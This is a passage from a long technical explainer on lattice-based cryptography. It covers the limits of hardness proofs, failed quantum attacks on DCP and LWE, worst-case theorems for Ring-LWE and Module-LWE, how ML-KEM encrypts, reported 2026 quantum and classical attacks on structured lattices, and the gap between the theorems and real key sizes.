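NP-hardness almost certainly stops at √n because of a second class of problems, coNP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if its "yes" answers have proofs that an efficient algorithm can check, and in coNP if its "no" answers do. For GapSVP, a short nonzero vector proves a "yes". A "no" is harder to prove because it means that none of the infinitely many nonzero lattice vectors is short.

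In 1998 Oded Goldreich and Shafi Goldwasser showed how a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a sceptic that every non-zero lattice vector is longer than γd. The sceptic adds a random vector of length up to γd/2 to a secret lattice point and shows the prover the result, and the prover must name the original point. If the claim is true, the balls of radius γd/2 around different lattice points don't overlap, so the prover can always answer. If the lattice has a non-zero vector of length at most d, the prover often has to guess. Peikert later used the same test for LWE, with an LWE solver in place of the prover.

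The value √n comes from the geometry of balls. A random point in an n-dimensional ball of radius R is typically about R/√n away from the centre in any one direction, so two such balls overlap substantially only if their centres are within about R/√n of each other. When R = γd/2 and the centres are d apart, this requires γ to be at least about √n. As γ falls below that, the overlap shrinks until the prover almost never has to guess, even when the claim is false.

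Aharonov and Regev replaced this conversation with a written proof in 2004. To show that a target is far from a lattice, the prover lists vectors w from the dual lattice. For any point x, the sceptic can compute the average of cos(2π⟨w, x⟩) over the list, where ⟨w, x⟩ is the inner product. This average is exactly 1 at every lattice point, because the inner products there are whole numbers. If the lattice is the multiples of 5 on a line, for example, w = 1/5 gives a wave that is 1 at 0, 5 and 10 and −1 halfway between them. The sceptic checks that the average is small at the target. The sceptic also checks that the vectors, taken together, are short enough in every direction that the average can't fall quickly as x moves away from a lattice point. If both checks pass, the target can't be near a lattice point. A known reduction turns this into a proof for GapSVP, again at a factor of about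 √n.

Suppose GapSVP at this factor were NP-hard through a reduction that turns each formula into a lattice. One could then prove that a formula has no satisfying assignment by converting it into a lattice and writing down Aharonov and Regev's list. Every "no" instance of an NP problem would have a short proof, so NP would equal coNP, which most researchers think is false. The same holds at larger factors, including n and n^1.5. The problem could still be hard. Factoring is widely believed to be hard, and its yes-or-no form is also in both NP and coNP.

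### Why encryption can't simply start from an NP-complete problem

Ajtai's method therefore can't base cryptography on NP-hardness unless its factor falls below √n. The slow reductions of Brakerski, Golovnev and colleagues come close to √n, but they need a lattice problem that takes 2^(εn) steps. NP-hardness alone doesn't guarantee that, because if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, even 3-SAT doesn't take that long.

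In 1993 Feigenbaum and Fortnow provided a different kind of evidence by proving that if any NP-complete problem had a random self-reduction that fixes all its queries in advance, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. The hierarchy arranges problem classes in levels, starting with NP and coNP, and most researchers believe that each level includes harder problems than the one before.

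Their proof would use the self-reduction to certify that a formula is unsatisfiable. Suppose the reduction makes one query per run, and 30% of its random queries are satisfiable. A verifier runs it 1,000 times on the formula and sends all the queries to a prover. Whenever the prover answers "satisfiable", it must supply a satisfying assignment, so it can lie only by calling a satisfiable query unsatisfiable. The verifier expects about 300 assignments and rejects if it gets fewer than 260. The true number rarely exceeds 340, so a prover that passes has lied about at most 80 or so queries. If the reduction is right for three quarters of its random choices, errors and lies together spoil at most about a third of the runs, so the majority answer is correct.

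The verifier has to know the 30% in advance. The queries' distribution depends only on the formula's length, so one number per length is enough. A verifier given that number could check a proof of any "no" answer to an NP problem, and the collapse follows.

Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the result to reductions from an NP-complete problem to any problem in NP with an efficiently generated distribution. In these reductions, the distribution of queries may depend on the formula, so the verifier can't know what share of the queries is satisfiable. Their prover must also show how much more often the reduction makes each query than the problem's distribution would produce it. The heavily over-represented queries make up only a small share of that distribution, so a solver that works on average may fail on them, and the reduction must still succeed. The verifier can therefore treat those queries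 as failures and apply the counting argument to the rest.

Both proofs need queries fixed in advance. If later queries depended on earlier answers, one false answer could change all the queries after it, and the verifier would have no expected number to compare with. Ajtai's reduction chooses its queries adaptively, since each round works with vectors found in earlier rounds. The theorems therefore don't rule out an Ajtai-style reduction from an NP-complete problem, but nobody has found one.

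### How a quantum puzzle is linked to lattices

Without a proof of hardness, confidence in the premise depends on how attempts to refute it have fared. Two recent attempts came from quantum computing, where much of the work on lattice problems relies on the dihedral coset problem (DCP). The problem is named after the dihedral group, the set of rotations and flips of a regular polygon. Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring works with rotations alone, and adding flips seems to be enough to make it fail.

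In DCP, the secret is a number s modulo N. Each sample is a quantum register that holds (0, x) and (1, x + s) in superposition, with a new random x every time. For N = 16, s = 5 and x = 9, the register holds (0, 9) and (1, 14). Measuring it directly returns only one of the two pairs, and because x is random, that pair reveals nothing about s.

Applying a quantum Fourier transform to the number and measuring the result gives a random label k and leaves a single quantum bit whose two parts differ in phase by ks/N of a full turn. If k is N/2 = 8, the difference is 2.5 turns for s = 5, which has the same effect as half a turn, and 3 turns for s = 6, which has the same effect as none. A measurement can distinguish these cases and so reveal whether s is odd or even. When N has thousands of digits, the label N/2 almost never occurs, so an algorithm has to combine samples until their labels add up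 to N/2.

Regev linked this problem to lattices in 2002. Suppose a lattice has a vector u much shorter than any vector not parallel to it. The reduction puts a huge number of lattice points in superposition, some marked 0 and the others marked 1, so that each point marked 0 has a partner marked 1 exactly u away. This requires guessing only a little information about u. The reduction then divides space into cubes and measures which cube the point is in. If the cubes are wide enough to hold two partners but too narrow to hold other pairs, the measurement leaves two partners in superposition. Packing each partner's coordinates into a single number produces a DCP sample whose secret encodes u. The reduction also applies to LWE, because the errors in an LWE instance form an unusually short vector in a suitable lattice.

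Sometimes a cube's wall separates the partners, which makes the sample useless. Wider cubes make this rarer, but they only work if the lattice's other vectors are longer. The share of bad samples that a DCP algorithm can tolerate therefore determines the approximation factor.

Greg Kuperberg published the best general method in 2003. It combines samples whose labels agree in some digits, much as Blum, Kalai and Wasserman did for noisy equations, and takes 2^(O(√log N)) steps. For a lattice of dimension n, N has about n² digits, so the method takes time exponential in n and is no faster than classical methods.

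Bai, Jangir and colleagues did much better in *A Quasi-polynomial Time Algorithm for the Extrapolated Dihedral Coset Problem* (2025), on a variant whose samples combine more than two points and whose modulus is a power of 2. Their algorithm takes about n^(polylog n) steps, only slightly more than polynomial, but it needs about as many samples as steps. The reduction from standard LWE supplies only polynomially many samples, so LWE is unaffected.

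### Chen's algorithm and Simon's

On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen announced an efficient quantum algorithm for LWE when the modulus q is large compared with the errors. With m samples and errors of width αq, q had to be at least about (αq)⁴m². Regev's theorem requires αq to be about √n, and m is about n, so q comes to about n⁴ and α to about n^(−3.5). Combined with Regev's reduction, the algorithm would have solved GapSVP and SIVP on every lattice to within a factor of about n/α, or n^4.5.

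Regev's cipher was safe even if the claim held, since its modulus is only about n². Chen also noted that the algorithm didn't apply to Kyber, which became the main US standard for quantum-resistant encryption. In *That IACR preprint*, Aaronson thought that some other protocols based on LWE would survive too, but "in a much more precarious position". Peikert argues that the exact factor hardly matters, because other researchers would soon improve any approach that worked.

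The algorithm started from a superposition of points evenly spaced along a line in the direction of the secret, similar to the samples that Bai and colleagues later studied. Nine quantum steps were meant to turn this superposition into one exact linear equation, and about n repetitions would give enough equations to solve by ordinary elimination. Eight days after the announcement, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick found an error in the ninth step. That step treated parts of the quantum state as independent when they were entangled, so extracting information from one would disturb the others. Chen couldn't fix the error and withdrew the claim.

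In August 2026 Daniel Simon, of Amazon Web Services, tried to solve DCP directly. Simon followed a method of Regev's that adds up the labels of a random subset of samples and then has to erase the record of which samples it used. As in the quantum step for LWE, a computer can erase the record only by recomputing it from what remains, which here is the total. Finding the subset from its total is the subset sum problem, on which Merkle and Hellman built their cipher. Regev's method assumed a solver for this problem, and Simon proposed a way to erase the record without one.

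Simon's algorithm was supposed to tolerate one bad sample in every O(log n), which would have reduced the approximation factor to √n, up to logarithmic factors, below any that cryptography uses. Readers soon found substantial errors in the proof. On 13 August Peikert pointed out that these errors weren't enough to rule out the algorithm, because an algorithm can work even if its first proof is wrong.

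Two days later, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026), in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP*, proved that the algorithm itself can't find the last bit of the secret with any useful advantage over guessing. They show that it would behave almost identically if it used only the leading third of each label when erasing the record. No algorithm of this type can succeed if it ignores that much of each label. They published the proof in a form that the proof checker Lean 4 can verify. Their result applies to a much broader class of algorithms than Simon's, and suggests that any future attempt based on Regev's approach will have to rely heavily on the labels when erasing the record.

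Both algorithms failed for reasons specific to their design, so neither failure shows that lattice problems are hard for quantum computers.

### Three new papers on unstructured lattices

Anthropic's release of 30 November 2026 included a quasi-polynomial quantum attack on structured lattices and three papers on general lattices. The three papers are about how lattice problems relate to each other and to encryption. They contain 51 main theorems in total, according to the newsletter 每日天使, which lists their titles and contents.

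***Approximate search SVP reduces to SIS and SIVP and, quantumly, to LWE and GapSVP.*** Search SVP asks for a vector within a factor γ of the shortest, while GapSVP asks only for an estimate of the shortest length. The earlier theorems covered GapSVP but did not fully cover search SVP. Consider the lattice generated by (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1000). The vectors (900, 0, 0), (0, 900, 0) and (0, 0, 1000) solve SIVP even for γ = 1, because any three independent vectors must include one of length at least 1,000. Yet each is at least 900 times as long as the shortest vector. Ajtai's guarantee of finding the shortest vector doesn't apply to this lattice either, because it requires all comparably short vectors to be parallel.

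The new theorem shows that a SIS solver can also be used to find short vectors in lattices like this one. Anyone who can find a nearly shortest vector can also estimate the length of the shortest vector, so assuming that the vector is hard to find is weaker than assuming that the length is hard to estimate. The hardness of SIS, and of LWE through a quantum reduction, now follows from the weaker assumption.

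The dual attack uses short SIS solutions to solve LWE. A converse uses the ability to solve LWE to find short vectors. *A converse of the dual attack* shows that for small relative errors, SIVP and LWE are equally hard for quantum computers, so an efficient quantum algorithm for either would give one for the other. Regev's theorem gave one direction, which left open that LWE might stay secure even if SIVP turned out to be easy. The paper rules this out at these error rates, so the worst-case assumption is necessary as well as sufficient for LWE to be secure there. However, LWE is also easiest when relative errors are small.

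*Public-key encryption from GapSVP within Õ(n), classically* constructs a cipher that is secure if GapSVP is hard at a factor of about n, with a reduction that doesn't need a quantum computer. Regev's cipher needed a factor of about n^1.5 and a quantum reduction. The new factor for encryption is the same as the one in Micciancio and Regev's theorem for hash functions.

These theorems let cryptographers assume less, but GapSVP, SIVP and search SVP could still turn out to be easy. The evidence that they are hard is the lack of successful attacks. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, described the general lattice problems as "apparently still standing" on the day of the release. Anthropic's failure to find a better attack on unstructured systems adds to this evidence, but how much it adds depends on how much effort went into the search. The Cryptography Incident Review Group has asked AI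 companies to publish what they attempted, which systems they failed to break, and how much effort they spent on each.

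## Structured lattices: the same theorem with a narrower worst case

Most lattice encryption in use today relies on two variants of LWE, called Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in which the random numbers follow an algebraic pattern that makes keys much smaller. Both variants have their own worst-case theorems, but the worst case covers only lattices with the same pattern.

### Keys one-twelfth the size

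FrodoKEM uses plain LWE, and ML-KEM uses Module-LWE. Both are key encapsulation mechanisms, which give two computers a short random key to use with a faster cipher. The US standards institute NIST selected Kyber in 2022 and published its final form, ML-KEM, as a standard in 2024. NIST also considered FrodoKEM but did not select it. The smallest versions of FrodoKEM and ML-KEM are designed for the same level of security.

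| | FrodoKEM-640 | ML-KEM-512 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the random table | 409,600 | 1,024 |
| Public key | 9,616 bytes | 800 bytes |
| Ciphertext | about 9,700 bytes | 768 bytes |

An ML-KEM-512 public key fits in one ordinary internet packet, while a FrodoKEM-640 key needs seven. Both schemes publish a short seed from which anyone can compute the random table, instead of the table itself, so nearly all of the public key consists of the right-hand sides of the equations. FrodoKEM-640 has 5,120 of these numbers, because it uses eight secrets of 640 numbers each, and ML-KEM-512 has 512.

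### One polynomial instead of a table

The saving comes from replacing lists of numbers with polynomials. One example is the set of polynomials with four coefficients modulo 17, multiplied under the rule x⁴ = −1. The rule turns x⁴ into −1, x⁵ into −x, and so on, so products never have a term above x³. Adding, subtracting or multiplying two members of the set therefore gives another member, and a set like this is called a ring.

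Let a = 2 + 7x + 11x² + 4x³ be a random polynomial and s = 3 + 5x + x³ the secret. Multiplying a by x shifts its coefficients one place and changes the sign of the one that wraps around, giving −4 + 2x + 7x² + 11x³. The product a·s is therefore the same as multiplying the secret's coefficients (3, 5, 0, 1) by this table, whose columns are a, xa, x²a and x³a:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −11 | −7 |
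| 7 | 2 | −4 | −11 |
| 11 | 7 | 2 | −4 |
| 4 | 11 | 7 | 2 |

The result is (13, 3, 13, 1) modulo 17. Adding the errors (1, −1, 0, 1) gives (14, 2, 13, 2), which forms one Ring-LWE sample together with a. The sample contains four noisy equations in the four unknown coefficients, but only four random numbers determine all 16 entries of the table. With polynomials of degree below n, one sample replaces n samples of plain LWE, and n random numbers replace n².

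Multiplication is also faster. Modulo 17, x⁴ + 1 is zero at 2, 8, 9 and 15, and one can multiply two polynomials in this ring by multiplying their values at those four points. At x = 2, for example, a is 7 and s is 4, so the product is 28, which is 11 modulo 17. The polynomial with coefficients (13, 3, 13, 1) also has the value 11 there. A method similar to the fast Fourier transform quickly computes the values at all four points and converts the products back to coefficients.

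The choice of ring matters for security. If the rule were x⁴ = 1 instead of x⁴ = −1, an attacker could replace x by 1 throughout a sample. The errors would then add up, and with a large modulus their sum would still be small. The attacker could try every possible value of s(1), keep the one that fits many samples, and so recognise LWE samples. This fails under the rule x⁴ = −1 because 1 is not a root of x⁴ + 1. Modulo 17, 2 is a root, but replacing x by 2 combines the errors (1, −1, 0, 1) into 1 − 2 + 8 = 7, and in general the result can be almost anything modulo 17.

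### How ML-KEM encrypts

In Module-LWE, the secret is a list of k polynomials, s₁ to s_k, and each sample consists of k random polynomials, a₁ to a_k, together with a₁s₁ + … + a_ks_k + e. The number k is the rank, and the number of coefficients in each polynomial, n, is the ring degree. Rank 1 gives Ring-LWE, and ring degree 1 gives plain LWE. ML-KEM fixes n = 256 and the modulus q = 3,329. Its three versions, ML-KEM-512, ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024, have ranks 2, 3 and 4, and the number in each name is k times n.

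The receiver expands a seed into a k × k table A of random polynomials, draws lists s and e of polynomials with small coefficients, and publishes the seed and t = As + e. To encrypt a 256-bit message m, with one bit per coefficient, the sender draws small r, e₁ and e₂ and computes

u = Aᵀr + e₁ and v = tᵀr + e₂ + 1,665m,

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The number 1,665 is half the modulus, rounded up. The receiver computes v − sᵀu. The terms containing A cancel, leaving 1,665m plus eᵀr + e₂ − sᵀe₁, which is small. Each coefficient close to zero is a 0, and each one close to 1,665 is a 1. The sender also drops the last few binary digits of u and v, which shortens the ciphertext and adds a little more error.

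The sender in ML-KEM creates new samples with r as their secret, whereas Regev's sender adds up existing ones. An eavesdropper who can't solve decision Module-LWE can't distinguish t from random polynomials, or u and v from random polynomials once t is replaced with random polynomials. A single polynomial v therefore hides 256 bits.

To protect against attackers who submit ciphertexts of their own, the sender derives r and the errors from the message. The receiver decrypts, encrypts the result again, and returns an unrelated key if the two ciphertexts differ. According to Ryan, most web servers and browsers now support ML-KEM, and the messaging services Signal and iMessage use it.

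### Lattices with a symmetry

The worst-case theorem for Ring-LWE concerns ideal lattices. An ideal is a set of polynomials in a ring that contains the sum of any two of its members and the product of any member with any polynomial in the ring. Writing each polynomial as its list of coefficients turns the ideal into a lattice.

The lattice generated by (2, 1) and (−1, 2) is an ideal lattice for the rule x² = −1. The vector (2, 1) stands for 2 + x, and multiplying by x gives 2x + x² = −1 + 2x, which is the other basis vector. In the plane, multiplying by x is a quarter turn, which maps this lattice to itself. The lattice generated by (2, 1) and (0, 3) is not ideal. A quarter turn takes (2, 1) to (−1, 2), which is outside the lattice because every vector in it has an even first coordinate.

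Few lattices are ideal. Of the six lattices of whole-number vectors in the plane whose basis spans a box of area 5, only the grid above and its mirror image are ideal. In four dimensions, 5,220 such lattices have a box of volume 17, but only four are ideal for the rule x⁴ = −1, one for each of its roots modulo 17 (2, 8, 9 and 15). A small family could still contain the hardest lattices, so being rare doesn't make ideal lattices easy.

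However, one worst-case problem, GapSVP, becomes easy for factors of √n and above on ideal lattices for the rule xⁿ = −1, where n is a power of two. Let v be a shortest non-zero vector in such a lattice. Multiplying v by x repeatedly gives n independent vectors of the same length. They span a box of volume at most ‖v‖ⁿ, which can't be smaller than the volume V of the lattice's own box, so v has length at least V^(1/n). By Minkowski's theorem, its length is also at most √n · V^(1/n). V is easy to compute from a basis, and it gives the length of v to within a factor of √n. The assumption behind Ring-LWE therefore has to be that short vectors are hard to find, even though their approximate length is known.

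### The theorems for rings and modules

Vadim Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev published the worst-case theorem for Ring-LWE in 2010. *Beyond LWE* (2026) describes the theorem's first part as a quantum reduction modelled on Regev's. If an efficient algorithm solves search Ring-LWE with a suitable error, then an efficient quantum algorithm finds, in every ideal lattice of that ring, a nonzero vector at most a fixed power of n times as long as the shortest. Like Regev's, the reduction runs in rounds, but it multiplies polynomials instead of taking inner products, so each lattice sample gives n equations.

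The second part reduces search to decision. Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev do this by guessing the value of s at one root. Regev's method of guessing one number of the secret at a time doesn't work here, because adding a random number to one coefficient of a changes every coefficient of a·s, so testing a guess would require knowing all of s. In the example modulo 17, the reduction changes a by adding a random multiple of a polynomial that is zero at 8, 9 and 15. This changes a·s only at the root 2. The amount of change depends on s only through its value at 2, so there are only 17 guesses to test.

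The ring's symmetry extends this argument to the other roots. Replacing x by x³ in a sample produces a valid sample whose secret has, at 2, the value that s has at 8. The replacement only reorders the errors' coefficients and changes some of their signs, so the errors stay small. This argument requires a modulus for which xⁿ + 1 has n roots. The later theorem of Peikert, Regev and Stephens-Davidowitz reduces ideal-lattice problems directly to decision Ring-LWE and, as *Beyond LWE* notes, works for any modulus. That matters for ML-KEM because x²⁵⁶ + 1 has no roots modulo 3,329 and splits only into factors of degree two.

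Adeline Langlois and Damien Stehlé proved the corresponding theorems for Module-LWE and for Module-SIS, the structured form of Ajtai's problem. Their worst case consists of module lattices, which contain lists of k polynomials and are closed under multiplication by every polynomial in the ring. A module lattice of rank k over a ring of degree n has dimension kn, so designers can choose how much structure to use. A general lattice of dimension 1,024 takes about a million numbers to describe. A typical module lattice with rank 4 and ring degree 256 takes about 4,000, and an ideal lattice with a single generator takes 1,024.

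Martin Albrecht and Amit Deo reduced Module-LWE with rank k and modulus q to Ring-LWE with modulus q^k. According to *Beyond LWE*, the reduction increases the relative error by a factor of n^(c+1/2)√k, for any constant c > 0. For rank 2 and ML-KEM's modulus, the Ring-LWE modulus would be about 11 million, and with n = 256 the relative error would grow more than 22 times. The two problems are therefore easy or hard together, up to polynomial losses, but a Ring-LWE attack at one set of parameters doesn't immediately break a Module-LWE scheme of similar size.

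In all these theorems, "worst case" means the hardest lattice with the required structure. Regev's theorem shows that plain LWE is secure if any lattices of dimension n are hard for quantum computers, even if those lattices have no symmetry. The Ring-LWE theorem assumes that the hard lattices are ideal lattices in one particular ring. This is a stronger assumption, because an algorithm could refute it by using the symmetry and still fail on every other lattice.

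There was already evidence of such algorithms. In 2017 Ronald Cramer, Léo Ducas and Benjamin Wesolowski gave an efficient quantum algorithm for ideal lattices in the rings cryptographers use, with an approximation factor of about 2^(√n), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. No known efficient algorithm comes close to that factor on general lattices. The factor is still far larger than any fixed power of n, so *Beyond LWE* describes this kind of result as important for the foundations of Ring-LWE but not for its concrete security.

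### A self-reduction at fixed rank

Langlois and Stehlé's theorem reduces one kind of problem to another. A random self-reduction would instead show that short vectors are about as hard to find in random module lattices as in the worst ones. Until recently this was known only for ideal lattices. *Average hardness of SIVP for module lattices of fixed rank* (de Boer, Page and colleagues, 2025) proves it for every fixed rank above 1, assuming the Extended Riemann Hypothesis.

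In the unstructured case, the reduction takes any lattice, picks a large prime p, and keeps a random sublattice that contains one in every p of the lattice's points. For large enough p, this sublattice is distributed almost like a uniformly random lattice, so a solver that works on random lattices will find short vectors in it. These vectors also belong to the original lattice, so the reduction can return them unchanged. In dimension n, they are longer than the shortest possible by an extra factor of about p^(1/n), because the sublattice has fewer points. In dimension 100, a prime near 100^100 makes them longer by a factor of only about 100.

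The method fails if the lattice has an extremely short vector. Every sublattice the reduction might pick contains p times that vector, which may still be much shorter than anything in a typical random lattice. Making p larger would solve this, but it would also increase the approximation factor. Ideal lattices can't have this problem, because repeatedly multiplying a short vector by x gives short vectors in every direction. With two or more polynomials per vector, the multiples of one short vector cover only some of the dimensions, and the lattice can be much sparser in the others.

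de Boer and colleagues therefore treat three cases. If the lengths are extremely unequal, LLL can detect the gap, and the reduction splits the lattice into parts of smaller dimension. If they are moderately unequal, the reduction first converts the lattice into a more balanced one. It then applies the random sublattice method, using prime ideals in place of prime numbers so that the sublattice keeps its module structure. For the rings in ML-KEM, the approximation factor grows by at most a fixed power of n when the rank is fixed. The loss may grow very quickly with the rank.

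This result doesn't apply directly to ML-KEM, because it concerns lattices drawn uniformly from all module lattices of a given rank, while an attacker on ML-KEM faces lattices built from a key, which contain an unusually short vector by design. Like the self-reduction for discrete logarithms, the result leaves open whether any of the instances are hard.

### Anthropic's quantum algorithm

One of the four papers that Anthropic released on 30 November 2026 gives a quantum algorithm for some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE and for related problems on module lattices. It works in rings with the rule xⁿ = −1, where n is a power of two, the same kind that ML-KEM uses. Leaving out smaller factors, CIRG gives its running time as

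n^(poly(k) log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank k. When k is fixed, this is n^(O(log n)), which is called quasi-polynomial time. It grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 would raise the cost from 2^100 to 2^121. An exponential cost would be squared.

The attack is much less effective against ML-KEM itself. CIRG estimates that attacking ML-KEM-512 would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations, and even they are far from feasible. With n = 256, n^(log₂ n) is only 2^64, so the rest must come from the dependence on rank and from the factors the formula omits.

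ML-KEM's parameters also scale in the way that slows the attack most. Its stronger versions keep the degree n at 256 and increase the rank, and the attack's running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank. The quasi-polynomial bound would matter for a scheme that kept the rank fixed and increased the degree. FN-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST selected along with Kyber, does this when it moves from degree 512 to 1,024. Ryan includes it among the schemes whose key strengths cryptographers should reassess, although the attack breaks none of them and becomes useful only at far larger degrees.

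Aaronson, writing just before the paper came out, concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". He accepted that the attack was impractical, but noted that later researchers often improve the constants in such algorithms. He also recalled asking in 2022 why NIST didn't accept larger keys in exchange for a problem with less structure, and said he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. He expected the field to fall back on generic LWE, the problem behind FrodoKEM.

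CIRG judges that the attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards". This judgment is about the sizes in use, so it is compatible with Aaronson's conclusion about how the required computation grows. After the paper came out, Aaronson added an update pointing to the exponential dependence on rank. He wrote that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that dependence (reproduced in Tsai 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon but doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic said the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two major standards, according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes.

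CIRG recommends that users keep adopting the new standards, at the highest security level they can support, and combine them with schemes based on different mathematics. It also wants NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if they are less efficient. Delay would leave people relying on older systems that a much smaller quantum computer could break. A joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) gave another reason to move to the new standards. Both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet, though they said these were unrelated to the lattice papers and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

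### What happens to the theorems

The theorems for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE remain true even where their premise fails. The Ring-LWE reduction turns any solver for random samples into a quantum algorithm that finds short vectors in every ideal lattice in the ring. Where the theorem covers the attack's parameters, a quasi-polynomial attack on random keys therefore also gives a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for the worst ideal lattices.

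A worst-case reduction rules out the kind of failure seen in the Merkle-Hellman cipher, whose random keys were easy to break even though the general problem stayed hard. An attack that also solves the worst-case problem is still possible.

Strictly speaking, a quasi-polynomial algorithm isn't efficient, so one could still assume that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm exists for the worst ideal lattices. The theorems would then still imply that no such algorithm solves Ring-LWE. But designers had relied on the stronger assumption that the best attack takes exponential time, so that a moderately larger key would be enormously harder to break. For quantum computers, and for a fixed rank in these rings, that assumption is now false. It may still hold for classical computers or when the rank grows. The attack doesn't affect the premise of Regev's theorem for plain LWE.

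### A classical attack through satisfiability

The classical attacks on structured lattices that followed the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are separate from Anthropic's quantum algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI both published refutations in late October 2026, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler one a month later. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with extensive prompting from Nigel Smart, presents one of the classical attacks. The attack is conditional because it assumes a theorem from the work on the hypothesis.

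The main version applies to Ring-LWE when q is a power of two, every coefficient of the secret is 0 or 1, and each error is one of W consecutive whole numbers. It has three steps.

1. Reduce the sample modulo a smaller power of two, 2^r. The equations still hold, because 2^r divides q. For W = 4, r = 4 is enough, so the attacker can work modulo 16.
2. Express the equations as a network of true-or-false constraints on the bits of the secret. Because of the ring structure, the number of connections grows only in proportion to nr for one sample.
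3. Use the new algorithm to find an assignment that satisfies all the constraints.

With the recommended choice of r, the chance that a wrong secret also fits is at most 2^(−n). The running time for one sample is 2^(O(nr/√log(nr))), compared with 2^n for trying every secret. When W is fixed, this is only slightly less than exponential. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, the exponent for r = 4 would be below n only when n exceeded 16,384. ML-KEM's modulus is an odd prime and its secrets aren't binary, so an attack on it would need the extensions that Smart derives under further hypotheses.

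The real threshold is far higher. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm for satisfiability is an exhaustive search on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes everything that fits in any computer's memory. Smart likewise concludes that, because of such cutoffs, the attack would not beat ordinary lattice reduction at any practical size.

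## From the theorem to real key sizes

The worst-case theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit, so a reduction counts as efficient even if it calls its solver n^50 times. A real key has a fixed n, usually between 500 and 1,500, and its owner needs to know how much work an attack would take at that size.

### The tightness gap

Suppose an attack on a cipher takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and a reduction uses it to solve a lattice problem in time T′ with probability ε′. The tightness gap is

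(T′/ε′) ÷ (T/ε).

T/ε is the average work per success. For example, if an hour's work breaks one key in a thousand, each success takes about a thousand hours. The gap is the factor by which the reduction multiplies this work.

If the best algorithm for the lattice problem takes 2^200 steps and the gap is 2^40, every attack on the cipher takes at least 2^160 steps, because a faster attack would give a faster lattice algorithm. If the gap is 2^220, the same argument shows only that an attack takes at least 2^(−20) steps, which is true of any attack. Polynomial gaps easily become this large. At n = 1,024, each factor of n adds 10 to the exponent, so a gap of n^20 is 2^200. An exponential running time eventually outgrows any fixed power of n, so the gap doesn't matter in theorems about large n.

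### Regev's reduction at dimension 1,024

In *Another look at tightness II* (2017), Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues calculated the gap for the parameters of Regev's cipher. Suppose a solver for decision LWE needs n^c samples, works for one secret in n^d₁, and has an advantage of 1/n^d₂ over guessing. The reduction then calls the solver about n^(11 + c + d₁ + 2d₂) times. The exponent includes 2d₂ because detecting an advantage of δ takes about 1/δ² trials.

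They took n = 1,024 and c = 1, and set d₁ and d₂ to 12.8, because n^(−12.8) is 2^(−128), the success probability that matters for 128-bit security. This makes the exponent 50.4 and the gap about 2^504. The fastest quantum algorithm then known for shortest vectors took about 2^(0.286n) steps, which is 2^293 here. Even an attack that broke the cipher in one step would give a lattice algorithm far slower than the existing ones, so the theorem doesn't rule out such an attack.

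Low success probabilities account for 384 of the 504 bits. Ajtai's reduction loses much less to them because it can check each SIS answer. At n = 1,024 it needs about half a million replacements and at most ten correct answers for each, so its gap is about 2^22, counting only calls to the solver.

Closing the gap would not be enough, because the worst-case problem also has to be hard at the chosen size. At n = 1,024, Micciancio and Regev's approximation factor for SIS is about 900,000, and n/α for Regev's cipher is about 3.3 million. By the usual rules of thumb for BKZ, an ordinary computer can reach factors like these on random lattices of that dimension.

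In *Concrete Security from Worst-Case to Average-Case Lattice Reductions*, Gärtner (2023) took both problems into account and designed a cipher that the theorem does protect. Gärtner streamlined Regev's reduction and assumed that SIVP is about as hard on the worst lattices as on random ones, since nothing suggests that random lattices are easier. For 128-bit security, the cipher needs a dimension of about 35,800, or 29,900 in a variant where the width of the errors varies. Even if the reduction took no time, the approximation factor would require a dimension of about 9,400. Ciphers used in practice have a dimension of about 1,000 when designed for 256-bit security. If Gärtner's cipher stored its keys the way FrodoKEM does, with eight secrets, a public key would take more than 500 kilobytes, compared with about 10 for FrodoKEM.

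An earlier thesis by Gates (2018) derived much smaller parameters, close to those in use, from the same theorem. Gärtner attributes most of the difference to Gates's assumption that approximating SIVP is as hard as solving a lattice problem exactly. By a rough calculation, if the worst-case problem were that hard, taking 2^(0.286n) steps, a dimension of about 1,800 would be enough to offset the gap that Chatterjee and colleagues found.

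The theorem for structured lattices has the same weakness. In *Concrete Analysis of Approximate Ideal-SIVP to Decision Ring-LWE Reduction*, Koblitz, Samajder and colleagues (2022) found a gap large enough to remove any meaningful guarantee. They also doubted that anyone could run the quantum part of the reduction in the foreseeable future.

### Errors narrower than the theorem allows

Regev's theorem also requires errors of width αq greater than 2√n. Dividing a width by √(2π), about 2.5, gives the standard deviation. At n = 768, the width must therefore exceed 55.4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 22.1.

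According to Quarkslab's parameter table, ML-KEM-768 makes each error by adding two random bits and subtracting two others, which gives an integer between −2 and 2. Each bit has a variance of 1/4, so the error's variance and standard deviation are both 1.

Part of the difference comes from slack in Regev's proof. *FrodoKEM*, by Glabush, Longa and colleagues, notes that a tighter analysis of essentially the same proof reduces the required standard deviation from √(2/π)·√n to anything above (1/(2π))·√n. The schemes in use still have standard deviations below the lower figure.

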